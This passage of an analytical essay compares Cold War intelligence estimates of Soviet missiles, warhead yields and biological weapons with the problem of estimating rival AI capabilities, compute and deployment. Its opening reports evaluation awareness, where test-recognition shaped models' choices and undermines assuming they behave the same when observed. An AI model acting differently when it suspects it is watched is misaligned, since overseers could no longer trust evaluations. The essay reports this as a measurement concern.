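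A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

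Both figures come from tests of behaviour. A model that recognises a mathematics test may still perform as well as it can, so recognition by itself is weak evidence that capability scores are too low. But it does weaken the assumption that a system performs the same whether or not it is being observed, which analysts could safely make about Soviet missiles. A missile could not detect the radar at Diyarbakir and shorten its flight in response. Its designers could have made it fly short, but they would have learned less from the flight.

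### Missile accuracy and warhead yield

American analysts argued for years about Soviet capabilities that no photograph could show. Accuracy was one of the most important. They expressed it as the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. American ICBMs stood in hardened underground silos, so a Soviet warhead had to land close to one to destroy it. If R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and C is the accuracy radius, the chance that a warhead destroys its target, assuming everything works, is

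P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

If R is 300 metres, a warhead with an accuracy radius of 200 metres has a 79 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and one with an accuracy radius of 400 metres has a 32 per cent chance. So a 200-metre difference in accuracy, after a flight of some 10,000 kilometres, could decide whether a surprise attack on the American silos looked feasible.

Radars and ships tracked Soviet test warheads as they fell on the Kamchatka peninsula and into the Pacific, and telemetry gave some information about the guidance system. Analysts could judge from this data how tightly the warheads clustered. But they did not know exactly where the Soviets had aimed, so a tight cluster in the wrong place could look like a success.

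By the late 1970s, many American officials believed that the newest Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, would soon be accurate enough to destroy most of America's missile silos. Politicians called this the "window of vulnerability". In 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19 was substantially less accurate than it had thought. Pavel Podvig later examined a Soviet official's papers and argued, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), that the Soviet missiles of the 1970s had never been able to carry out such an attack.

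R depends on the warhead's yield, the energy of its explosion, and the agencies were unsure about that too. Much of their evidence came from underground tests, which a treaty signed in 1974 limited to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimated the yield of a test from the strength of its shock waves, using a formula of roughly this form:

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a depends on the geology. American scientists had fitted the formula to their own tests in Nevada, where the rock deep beneath the site weakens the seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, weakens them less, so an explosion of the same yield there measured about 0.35 magnitude units higher. Anyone who ignored this difference would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, and mistake a legal test of 150 kilotons for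 one of about 440.

A warhead's lethal radius against a silo grows with the cube root of its yield, so a threefold overestimate of the yield inflates the radius by 44 per cent. For a missile that has a true lethal radius of 300 metres and lands within 300 metres of its target half the time, that error would raise the apparent chance of destroying a silo from 50 to 76 per cent.

American experts knew about the geological difference but disagreed about how much to correct for it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the limit, but many seismologists thought the evidence did not support the charge. In 1986 the CIA adopted a method that gave lower yield estimates. Two years later, each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site from close range. The Americans could then check their formula against a directly measured Soviet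 test, and the results favoured the lower estimates.

### Whether this is the same kind of uncertainty

The yield of a Soviet test was a fixed physical quantity that Soviet scientists had measured. A spy who photographed their records could have settled the argument over yield, and one cooperative experiment nearly did. AI developers have no equivalent record of what their models can do, because a developer such as Anthropic cannot record an ability it has not yet looked for.

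Missile accuracy is a closer match. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the American defense secretary, told senators that neither side could know how accurate its own missiles would be in a real war. Neither had ever fired them along the polar routes they would take. A stolen report on Soviet test flights to Kamchatka would therefore not have settled the question.

Missile designers had a much better idea of how accurate their missiles could get than AI developers have of what their models can do. They knew roughly how much error came from the gyroscopes, the engine cut-off and the warhead's fall through the atmosphere, and they could combine these into a total. To do much better they needed new equipment, which they had to test in flights that American radars could track. Nobody can yet draw up a similar list of what limits a language model, and someone can find a better prompt without running a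 test that outsiders could observe.

A model's chance of solving a task is as definite as a bomb's yield once the weights, prompt, tools and token limit are fixed, and a tester can measure it by repeating the task. The most a model can do is harder to determine. Let S(B) be the highest score anyone could get from the model by spending at most B on elicitation. S(B) can't fall as B grows, because a larger budget covers everything a smaller one does. If B includes unlimited further training, S(B) has no useful ceiling, since a developer could train the weights into a different and far better model.

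Uncertainty about a Soviet warhead's yield therefore differed in kind from uncertainty about an AI model's capabilities, because analysts were looking for a number that already existed in a Soviet laboratory. Uncertainty about a missile's accuracy differed more in degree, because the Soviets also had to guess how test results would carry over to other conditions. An estimate of an AI model's capabilities makes sense only if it specifies the resources available, for example what a Chinese military laboratory could get from GLM-5.2 with ten engineers, $1 million and three months.

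### Testing to a stated budget

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance across a range of token limits and comparing models at matched limits. An intelligence estimate could do the same for other kinds of effort. It could report the score that testers measured using a stated amount of money and staff time, then give a range, marked as a judgement, for how much a rival might add with a stated larger amount.

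Testers would first have to agree on how to count effort, which they don't at present. In many of its tests, CAISI counts each output token in full and each new input token at 23 per cent, then adds 2 per cent of all input, including text the model rereads. In AISI's tests, McFadyen and colleagues count all of these tokens in full. A run in which a model writes 300,000 tokens and receives 20 million, 1 million of them new, would use 930,000 tokens of CAISI's budget and 20.3 million of AISI's. Staff time also varies. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the software for two of the models in its time-horizon study and put less effort into the rest.

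Gringras and Salahshoor have proposed a 13-item checklist for reporting such settings. It would make scores easier to compare but would not show how much ability the testers had missed. To find out, CAISI and AISI could give several independent teams the same model, tasks and budget. If the teams reached similar scores, and doubling the budget added little, the reported range for the model's ability could be narrow. The range should be wide if one team did far better than the others, as happened with the two copies of Mythos Preview that disagreed about the HAWK attack.

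Open weights would also let CAISI run the unchanged GLM-5.2 again in July 2027, with the prompts, tools and harnesses that people use by then. The model's mathematics scores leave too little room for improvement, but it scored only 42 per cent on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. A score of 45 per cent in 2027 would mean that the 2026 result was close to what the model could do. If it scored 65 per cent instead, CAISI should have allowed for a far higher figure in 2026, and it could use the size of that error to set the ranges for newer models.

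## The absence of a deployed force to count

Even a perfect test of a Chinese model would not show how many copies of it China was running, or for whom. American agencies eventually got the number of Soviet missiles right because every missile ready to fire needed a launcher, and launchers were large and slow to build.

Chips are the closest thing AI has to a missile launcher, but the same chip can do civil and military work on the same day. American agencies faced a similar problem with the Soviet biological weapons programme, and they were much worse at assessing it than at assessing Soviet missiles.

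### What made a launcher countable

A Soviet missile silo was a deep shaft with a heavy lid, surrounded by fences and linked to new roads and cables. It was slow to build and had no civil use. A missile submarine took years to build in one of a few shipyards, and a satellite could photograph the hatches over its missile tubes. Once analysts found a launcher, they could keep it on their list, so each year's list would be mostly the previous year's plus whatever had been under construction.

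Arms treaties relied on the same properties. In a 1972 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their ICBM launchers at 1,054 and about 1,600 respectively, and capped their submarine missile tubes at 710 and 950. They limited launchers because neither side could count the missiles the other kept in storage. Each side checked with its own satellites and promised not to hide launchers from the other side's satellites.

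By the late 1970s many missiles carried several warheads, which satellites could not see because the nose cone hid them. The negotiators therefore wrote counting rules. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, some silos held older single-warhead missiles but looked like silos for a newer multi-warhead missile. The Soviets agreed to count them all as multi-warhead launchers.

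Treaty counting rules could be useful without being accurate. Under the 1991 START treaty, a heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. This worked because both governments could apply the rule to the same aircraft and get the same answer. The Modern War Institute essay makes the related point that deterrence theory developed while states tightly controlled "physically measurable nuclear arsenals".

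Missiles that looked alike were harder to count, but it could be done. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile and allowed the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for years and checked what came out. They could do this because a missile stage was too big to leave the factory unnoticed.

### How many copies a data centre can run

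A model has no comparable unit. The file of weights is the same whether it sits unused on a disk or does the work of a ministry. What matters is how many copies are working at once, meaning separate streams of work that the model carries on at the same time:

running copies = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second for each copy

Suppose a government controls 100,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, and each copy of an AI model writes 50 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as most people read. Together the chips produce 100 million tokens a second, enough for two million copies. These round numbers are illustrative, and modest changes in them make a large difference to the number of copies.

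| What the owner does with the 100,000 chips | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each copy | Running copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model as assumed above | 100 million | 50 | 2,000,000 |
| Runs each copy four times as fast, with the same total output | 100 million | 200 | 500,000 |
| Gives the copies long documents, which cuts output by three-quarters | 25 million | 50 | 500,000 |
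| Sets aside half the chips for research | 50 million | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| Trains a new model on all the chips | 0 | – | 0 |

The owner could move from the first row to the last in a day without changing anything a satellite could photograph. Power use might help a little to tell training from serving customers, since customer demand varies with the time of day and a training run usually continues overnight. But two million copies would use the same power whether they were writing advertisements or planning air raids.

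The conversion rate also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the whole gain applied to existing chips, the 100,000 chips in the example could run about 3.5 million copies a year later. The true number would probably be lower, because some of the gain probably came from better-designed chips.

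Even the number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That range is proportionally about as wide as the American estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers in September 1961. Although DeepMind belongs to a listed American company, outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else. OpenAI discloses how much power its computing uses, which narrows the range but doesn't show what the chips are used for. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

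In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a counting rule for AI anyway. They want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so they need to define which uses count. They want a rule that companies can't escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would leave no exempt compute for safety research. They therefore exempt some activities and, in doubtful cases, prefer to count too much.

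The SALT II negotiators made the same choice when they counted single-warhead missiles as multi-warhead ones. But they were counting silos that each side could see for itself. Westover and Sheffield's rule depends on what a company is using its chips for, which nobody can check without the company's records.

### The "dead zone" for arms control

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments are unlikely to open those records to a rival. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

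A technology falls into the dead zone when its military and civil uses look alike and it runs through much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to examine it closely to tell the uses apart, but doing so would expose many other secrets. To check a limit on military AI, they might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the model. A government that allowed this would show its rival how its forces worked and what its companies knew.

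Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it is more self-contained. An IAEA inspector who visits a power station learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. That helps explain why governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections, and why Vaynman and Volpe think a similar agency for AI models would fail.

A milder version of the conflict has already arisen between an American company and testers it had invited. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got a high level of access to Anthropic so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then cut from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details could help competitors. If Anthropic won't publish this information, it is hard to imagine the American government letting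 Chinese inspectors see it, or the Chinese government letting American inspectors see the equivalent.

Only half of Vaynman and Volpe's argument applies to intelligence estimates. Analysts still have trouble telling military AI from civil AI, but spies don't need the rival's consent and welcome any other secrets they find. AI's deep integration into the economy may even help them, because more people can notice a military project that shares a company's chips and staff. The chapter assumes that commercial breakthroughs will stay fairly visible, but warns that this openness could help conceal military work.

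Vaynman and Volpe think the line between civil and military AI can be preserved. In the 1960s both superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the armed forces had moved their missiles into remote silos to protect them from attack, while the space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. These choices made the two easy to tell apart, though they were made for other reasons. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and agree to set military AI apart in a similar way, with digital watermarks, special hardware or isolated networks.

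SALT II set a precedent by requiring bombers with cruise missiles to look different from those without. The US Air Force added a rounded fairing where the wing met the body of its cruise-missile B-52Gs, and Soviet satellites could see it. A software watermark is visible only to someone who can already examine the software, so it would help an inspector far more than a distant analyst. An isolated data centre with its own power supply would be a better signal, but a government could still run an unmarked military model on ordinary commercial chips.

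The cartel would also need conditions that may not last. Vaynman and Volpe say that members will cheat if they can keep a secret lead for long or gain a large advantage from it. Automated AI research could make both possible.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

What rivals can see matters most in a proposal by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence and dominate everyone else. The threatened state would wreck the project first. Its spies would find out what to target, and insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil the training. If that failed, the state could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Knowing this, neither side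 would try for a monopoly. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Nuclear deterrence could work despite bad estimates. A Soviet leader who misjudged the number of American missiles by a few hundred still knew that enough would survive to destroy his country. A threat of sabotage depends much more on timing, because the state making it has to act after the rival's project becomes dangerous and before it succeeds. So each side needs to know roughly how far the other's project has progressed.

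Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is feasible because they consider spying on AI projects relatively easy. They expect a huge American project in the desert to be clearly visible to satellites. Building it underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, which would give rivals more time to find and sabotage it.

A critique published that August, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to doubt that rivals would see enough.

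1. **Chips and data centres are incomplete measures of progress.** New algorithms, model designs and ways of using data may matter as much, as the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 suggested.
2. **Progress may come too fast.** A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival had understood what was happening.
3. **The work is spread across many places.** The critique counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and an agency would have to watch them all.
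4. **Spying can itself cause a crisis.** An agent sent to measure a rival's progress looks much like one sent to steal its methods, so both sides will tighten security and suspect the worst.

It also expects governments to understate their progress, to avoid provoking an attack. Khrushchev did the opposite when he boasted about mass-producing missiles.

The critique gives examples of both overestimating and underestimating a rival. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. American officials might also miss a powerful new model design altogether. The first error would be far more dangerous than the missile gap, which mostly cost money, because a government committed to sabotage might attack a harmless project. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that leaders act on what they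 believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

The second and third reasons seem most concerning when AI does the research itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical model that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. At the rates in the earlier example, 10,000 copies would need only 500 chips. Even if running at that speed took twenty times as many chips, the copies would occupy a tenth of the 100,000. An outside observer would have no way to tell those chips from the rest.

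Those researchers would also need chips for experiments, which could make the project larger and easier to find, though how much larger is uncertain. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each. The study concludes that limiting compute alone, even to eight H100 chips, probably wouldn't slow such discoveries dramatically. But among the improvements that took significant resources to develop, the compute required was doubling every year.

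### What satellites can still see

The best reply to the critique is that large AI projects remain hard to hide. The biggest data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips. According to the *Epoch impact report 2025*, Epoch AI's researchers use satellite images and permits to track such sites during construction. A country that wanted to double its AI capacity would probably have to reveal its intentions months ahead, as the Soviets did when they dug silos.

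A photograph of a data center doesn't show who is using its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest belongs to thousands of other users, any of whom could hand chips over to a government. Analysts can therefore make a rough estimate of the most a country could do with AI, but they can't tell from that estimate what it is doing.

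### Why compute is an imperfect guide to capability

The ceiling depends on how much capability a developer gets from its compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capability in recent years.

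A training run of 10²⁶ operations is easy to hide inside a large site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. New Carlisle could finish it in just over four days. A government with a large commercial data centre could borrow it for a week, so an analyst looking for a special military facility would not find one.

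Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion for regulators, warning in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. It also believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, who may therefore need more compute for the same result. That efficiency claim is flattering to Anthropic, but the lower threshold would probably bring more of its own models under regulation.

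"Most" also allows for exceptions. In backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong exchange, one user worried that the figures were bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the most dangerous capabilities need the largest runs, monitoring could still catch them for a while, though better algorithms would keep lowering the amount of compute to look for.

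Nobody knows how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The estimates collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. An analyst could know that a rival had used exactly 10²⁶ operations and still not know whether that was equivalent to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations with the previous year's methods or 3 × 10²⁸. The article casts doubt on the extremes and describes "several times per year" as plausible. Even if the range were only threefold to tenfold a year, the analyst's estimate would be uncertain by a factor of 11 after two years.

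Further training adds to the difficulty. Kaplan's article includes figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before that further training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The comparison is rough because the two companies measured loss on different text and the tests had different settings. Still, a spy who had stolen only the loss figures would have ranked GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored higher.

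Chips are still important. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A country's stock of chips is therefore better evidence of how fast it could improve its models than of how good they are now.

Kaplan's charts also included three models that Anthropic had not released, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported this to Chinese readers within hours. Chinese observers learned of the November model because Anthropic chose to publish a chart, and counting the company's chips could not have revealed it.

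### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Cold War analysts did not always have something to count. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards secretly expanded its work on them. Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, an officially civilian drug and vaccine organisation that also made real medicines.

Western agencies knew of several military laboratories and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. They suspected the Soviets were breaking the treaty, but badly underestimated the size of the programme and Biopreparat's part in it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials doubted their military value. This may have made it harder to believe the Soviets were investing so heavily in them.

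In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and some other scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson's team couldn't map where the victims had been until after the Soviet Union collapsed. They found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The argument over Sverdlovsk had lasted more than a decade, whereas air sampling had confirmed the first Soviet atomic test within weeks.

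The breakthrough came from insiders. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described work to turn plague and other diseases into strategic weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described a programme that had employed tens of thousands of people.

British and American inspectors visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, already knowing from Pasechnik what to look for. At one they found a steel chamber with dented walls, which suggested that someone had set off explosives inside. Their hosts blamed the dents on poor workmanship. Without Pasechnik's account, the inspectors might have had trouble challenging such answers, since much of the equipment they saw could also have made vaccines.

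The programme resembled AI most closely in its reserve capacity. Moscow relied partly on plants that could switch to making weapons on its order. Alibek said the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year. Satellite images showing no stockpile there would have revealed very little, just as a data centre's use by paying customers reveals little about what its owner could run in a war.

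In some respects Biopreparat was easier to spot than a military AI project. Work on deadly germs needs sealed laboratories, animals and test ranges, while military and commercial AI models run on the same chips. But foreigners can buy or download many Chinese models, whereas they could not get samples from Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk. The intelligence problem with AI is therefore worst for models built only for the state.

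The Biopreparat case counts against the claim that AI poses an entirely new problem, but it isn't reassuring. Intelligence agencies corrected their estimate of the missile gap in about four years, but took about sixteen to understand Biopreparat and needed a defector to do it.

### What would settle the question

An experiment could test how well analysts can tell from outside what a data centre is being used for. An American company could agree to switch one large site between training, serving customers and running a simulated military project, on dates known only to the organisers. Analysts would get satellite images, power readings and the volume of network traffic, and would try to identify the site's use each week. If they could tell training from customer service but did no better than chance on the military weeks, that would support Vaynman and Volpe's claim that military and civilian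 uses look alike.

Companies could also help by publishing the exact compute behind each model they have released. Kaplan has said that outside estimates were too high, but a list would show by how much, and whether the errors were similar across companies. If they were, analysts could correct their estimates of Chinese models. The list would also show how well compute predicts capability among models released within a few months of each other, when developers can use broadly similar methods.

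The split of compute between research and customers may be easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. If the shares stayed steady from month to month, analysts could apply them cautiously to a company that published nothing. If the shares swung widely, as they would at a company that moved most of its chips into each new training run, analysts could learn little about how many copies a rival was running, even from an exact count of its chips.

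## Which Cold War estimating practices still work

American intelligence officers learned some good habits from their Cold War mistakes. Most of these concern how analysts reason and write, so they don't depend on having launchers to count. The habits that fail for AI mostly relied on the Soviet Union building its weapons slowly and visibly.

### Stating probabilities in defined terms

In March 1951 the agencies judged in an NIE that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all worked on the text. He reports in *Words of Estimative Probability*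 that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meaning of the most common phrases.

| Phrase | Chance of the event (per cent) | Range allowed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 | 87–99 |
| Probable | 75 | 63–87 |
| Chances about even | 50 | 40–60 |
| Probably not | 30 | 20–40 |
| Almost certainly not | 7 | 2–12 |

The first version of the table had eleven phrases for probability, but the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought the scheme gave words a false precision, and he dropped the idea of printing the table in every NIE. The table also has no phrase for a 15 per cent chance. An analyst can avoid that problem by writing the number.

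This practice still works despite the five differences between AI and missiles, but forecasts about AI require more of it. Everyone would have known whether an army had invaded Yugoslavia, but whether a Chinese model has matched the best American one depends on the tests used. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was two months behind on the company's chosen tests and eight months behind on CAISI's. "China will probably match the best American model by next summer" is therefore vague even if "probably" means 75 per cent.

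A usable forecast has to define the event as well as give the odds. An analyst might write that there is a 30 per cent chance that, by 30 June 2027, a Chinese model anyone can download will score at least 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. (GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached that score, and the 30 per cent is only an illustration.) The forecast is specific enough that there could be no dispute in July 2027 about whether the event had happened.

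Latent capability is harder to put odds on. Kent's *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) distinguishes facts that the Soviets knew and the Americans didn't, such as the number of Bison bombers, from matters nobody knew because no one had yet decided them. It also mentions the population of Yemen, a definite number that nobody could supply, either because no one had tried to find out or because different methods had given different answers. What a model could do with the best possible tools is similarly unknown, and sometimes the most an analyst can say about it is Kent's "possible," with no modifier.

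### Separating what is observed from what is projected

Kent illustrated the difference with a photograph of an airfield. The runway is 10,000 feet long, which is a fact. The airfield is almost certainly military, which is a judgement about something that already exists. The other side will probably lengthen the runway, which is a guess about a decision it may not have made yet.

The forecasts that created the missile gap showed why readers need to know whether a statement describes existing capabilities or predicts future ones. Later reviews supported this. *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (Marchio 2016) describes the CIA's 1972 review of the main estimates of 1967. Judgements about what the Soviets and others could already do had held up well, but forecasts of particular weapons and force levels were sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off.

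A count can also contain a hidden projection. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by a third from their existing strength of 3,624,000. The latest NIE had put them at 4,325,000. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how the CIA made the US armed services justify their figures, and often they could not. The services had probably counted Soviet divisions correctly, but they had assumed that the average division was at 70 per cent of full strength, when the real level was about half that. By May the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct, although he had lied about his missiles the year before.

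An estimate of a Chinese model should label separately what was observed, what is inferred and what is projected. For GLM-5.2, the observation is its score of 42 per cent on CAISI's private software test in July 2026, which should be reported with the tools and token budget used. The inference is an estimate of what a Chinese military laboratory could get from the same weights with $1 million and three months. The projection is a forecast of what Z.AI's next model will do.

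Downloadable models give analysts far more to put in the first part of an estimate than their predecessors had on Soviet missiles. Analysts will often have almost nothing to put there about military use, and they should not fill the space with a count of China's chips just because that count is available.

### Avoiding mirror-imaging

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On 19 September the US intelligence agencies approved a special NIE on the buildup. They judged that its main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They acknowledged that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but said that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October a U-2 photographed the missile sites.

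Kent defended the estimate two years later. The CIA's inspector general had found that only eight of more than a thousand reports pointed to offensive missiles, and none of the eight had reached the drafters in time. The drafters had tried to see the problem as Soviet leaders would, and had looked at how cautiously Moscow had behaved in earlier crises. Kent wrote that they went wrong because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

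Michael Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, is less forgiving. He writes that the drafters imagined the Soviet leader as "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". They assumed that Moscow understood how strongly Americans felt about Cuba, and nothing in Kent's account suggests that anyone questioned this. But Khrushchev calculated that the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were working.

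Both men have a point. It would be unfair to expect a correct forecast from so little evidence, but the drafters could have stated the assumption and warned that their conclusion depended on it. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had already said in August that he expected missiles. The drafters also knew about mirror-imaging and still did it, so telling analysts to avoid it is not enough.

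The agencies made another, longer-lasting error in 1960, when they expected the Soviets to deploy about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets eventually deployed 709. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans, and they called Europe and Asia "peripheral". Soviet leaders had American nuclear forces nearby and did not consider those regions peripheral.

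This is probably the more useful warning for AI, because it concerns what the rival thinks it is competing for. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", because of both the industry's constraints and the government's priorities. If so, an analyst could go wrong by assuming that they want what American laboratories talk about, reaching AGI and automating research, in the same order. Someone who measures only the distance to the best American model could overlook progress in cheap models or in running models on Chinese chips.

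For each AI company, analysts could write down the goal they are assuming and what evidence would contradict it. DeepSeek has said that it wants to build AGI, while Z.AI told its investors that it expects most of its sales to come from businesses. If Z.AI turned business away and moved most of its chips from serving customers to research, analysts who had assumed that it was mainly pursuing sales would need to revise that assumption. Company accounts and job advertisements make such checks easier than they were for a Soviet design bureau.

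### Not overcorrecting for the last error

After the missile gap collapsed, the agencies' long-range forecasts went wrong in the other direction. The figures below are Garthoff's.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Date forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 |
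| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | Mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* notes that the agencies underestimated the number of Soviet launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had earlier overestimated it. The later errors were much smaller in proportion. The actual force in 1970 was about twice the top of the 1964 range, whereas the lowest figure in the joint forecast of February 1960 for mid-1961 was 35 times the actual number.

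Garthoff attributes this to the estimators' assumption that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would not try to match the American total, although the timing makes it look like overcorrection. The estimators had replaced one untested belief about Soviet aims with another. They were also unlucky in 1964, when Khrushchev, who had held down military spending, fell from power six days after they issued that year's estimate on 8 October.

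The evidence of overcorrection is better for the 1970s. Garthoff says the run of low forecasts made officials more alarmed about Soviet strength and contributed to fears of a "window of vulnerability".

When an estimate proves wrong, analysts should correct the assumption that failed and leave the rest of the estimate alone. Suppose an analyst underestimated DeepSeek by assuming that a company with fewer good chips must have much weaker models. The analyst should change the assumed relationship between compute and capability. Adding three months of progress to every later estimate of China as a precaution would distort estimates that didn't depend on that assumption.

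Some people want estimates to lean towards the worst plausible case as insurance. Cold War estimators often did this because they thought an underestimate could mean defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. Sherman Kent disagreed, arguing that readers who hear too many false alarms stop listening or become frightened and choose a drastically wrong policy.

Kent's argument is stronger for AI. A government that believed China was about to overtake it might rush through safety tests, or sabotage a data centre that posed no threat. An estimate can still include a worst case if it is kept separate from the most likely case and has its own probability.

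AI also gives analysts more chances to overreact. In July 2026, Kimi K3 made China seem to be catching up, but by November, Z.AI's delay made China seem to be falling behind. An office that revised its whole view after each event would have been wrong at least once.

### Recording dissent and setting up competing teams

Agencies could dissent in footnotes, but according to the Wilson Center, the Office of National Estimates usually pushed for a consensus because it thought policymakers would find one more useful.

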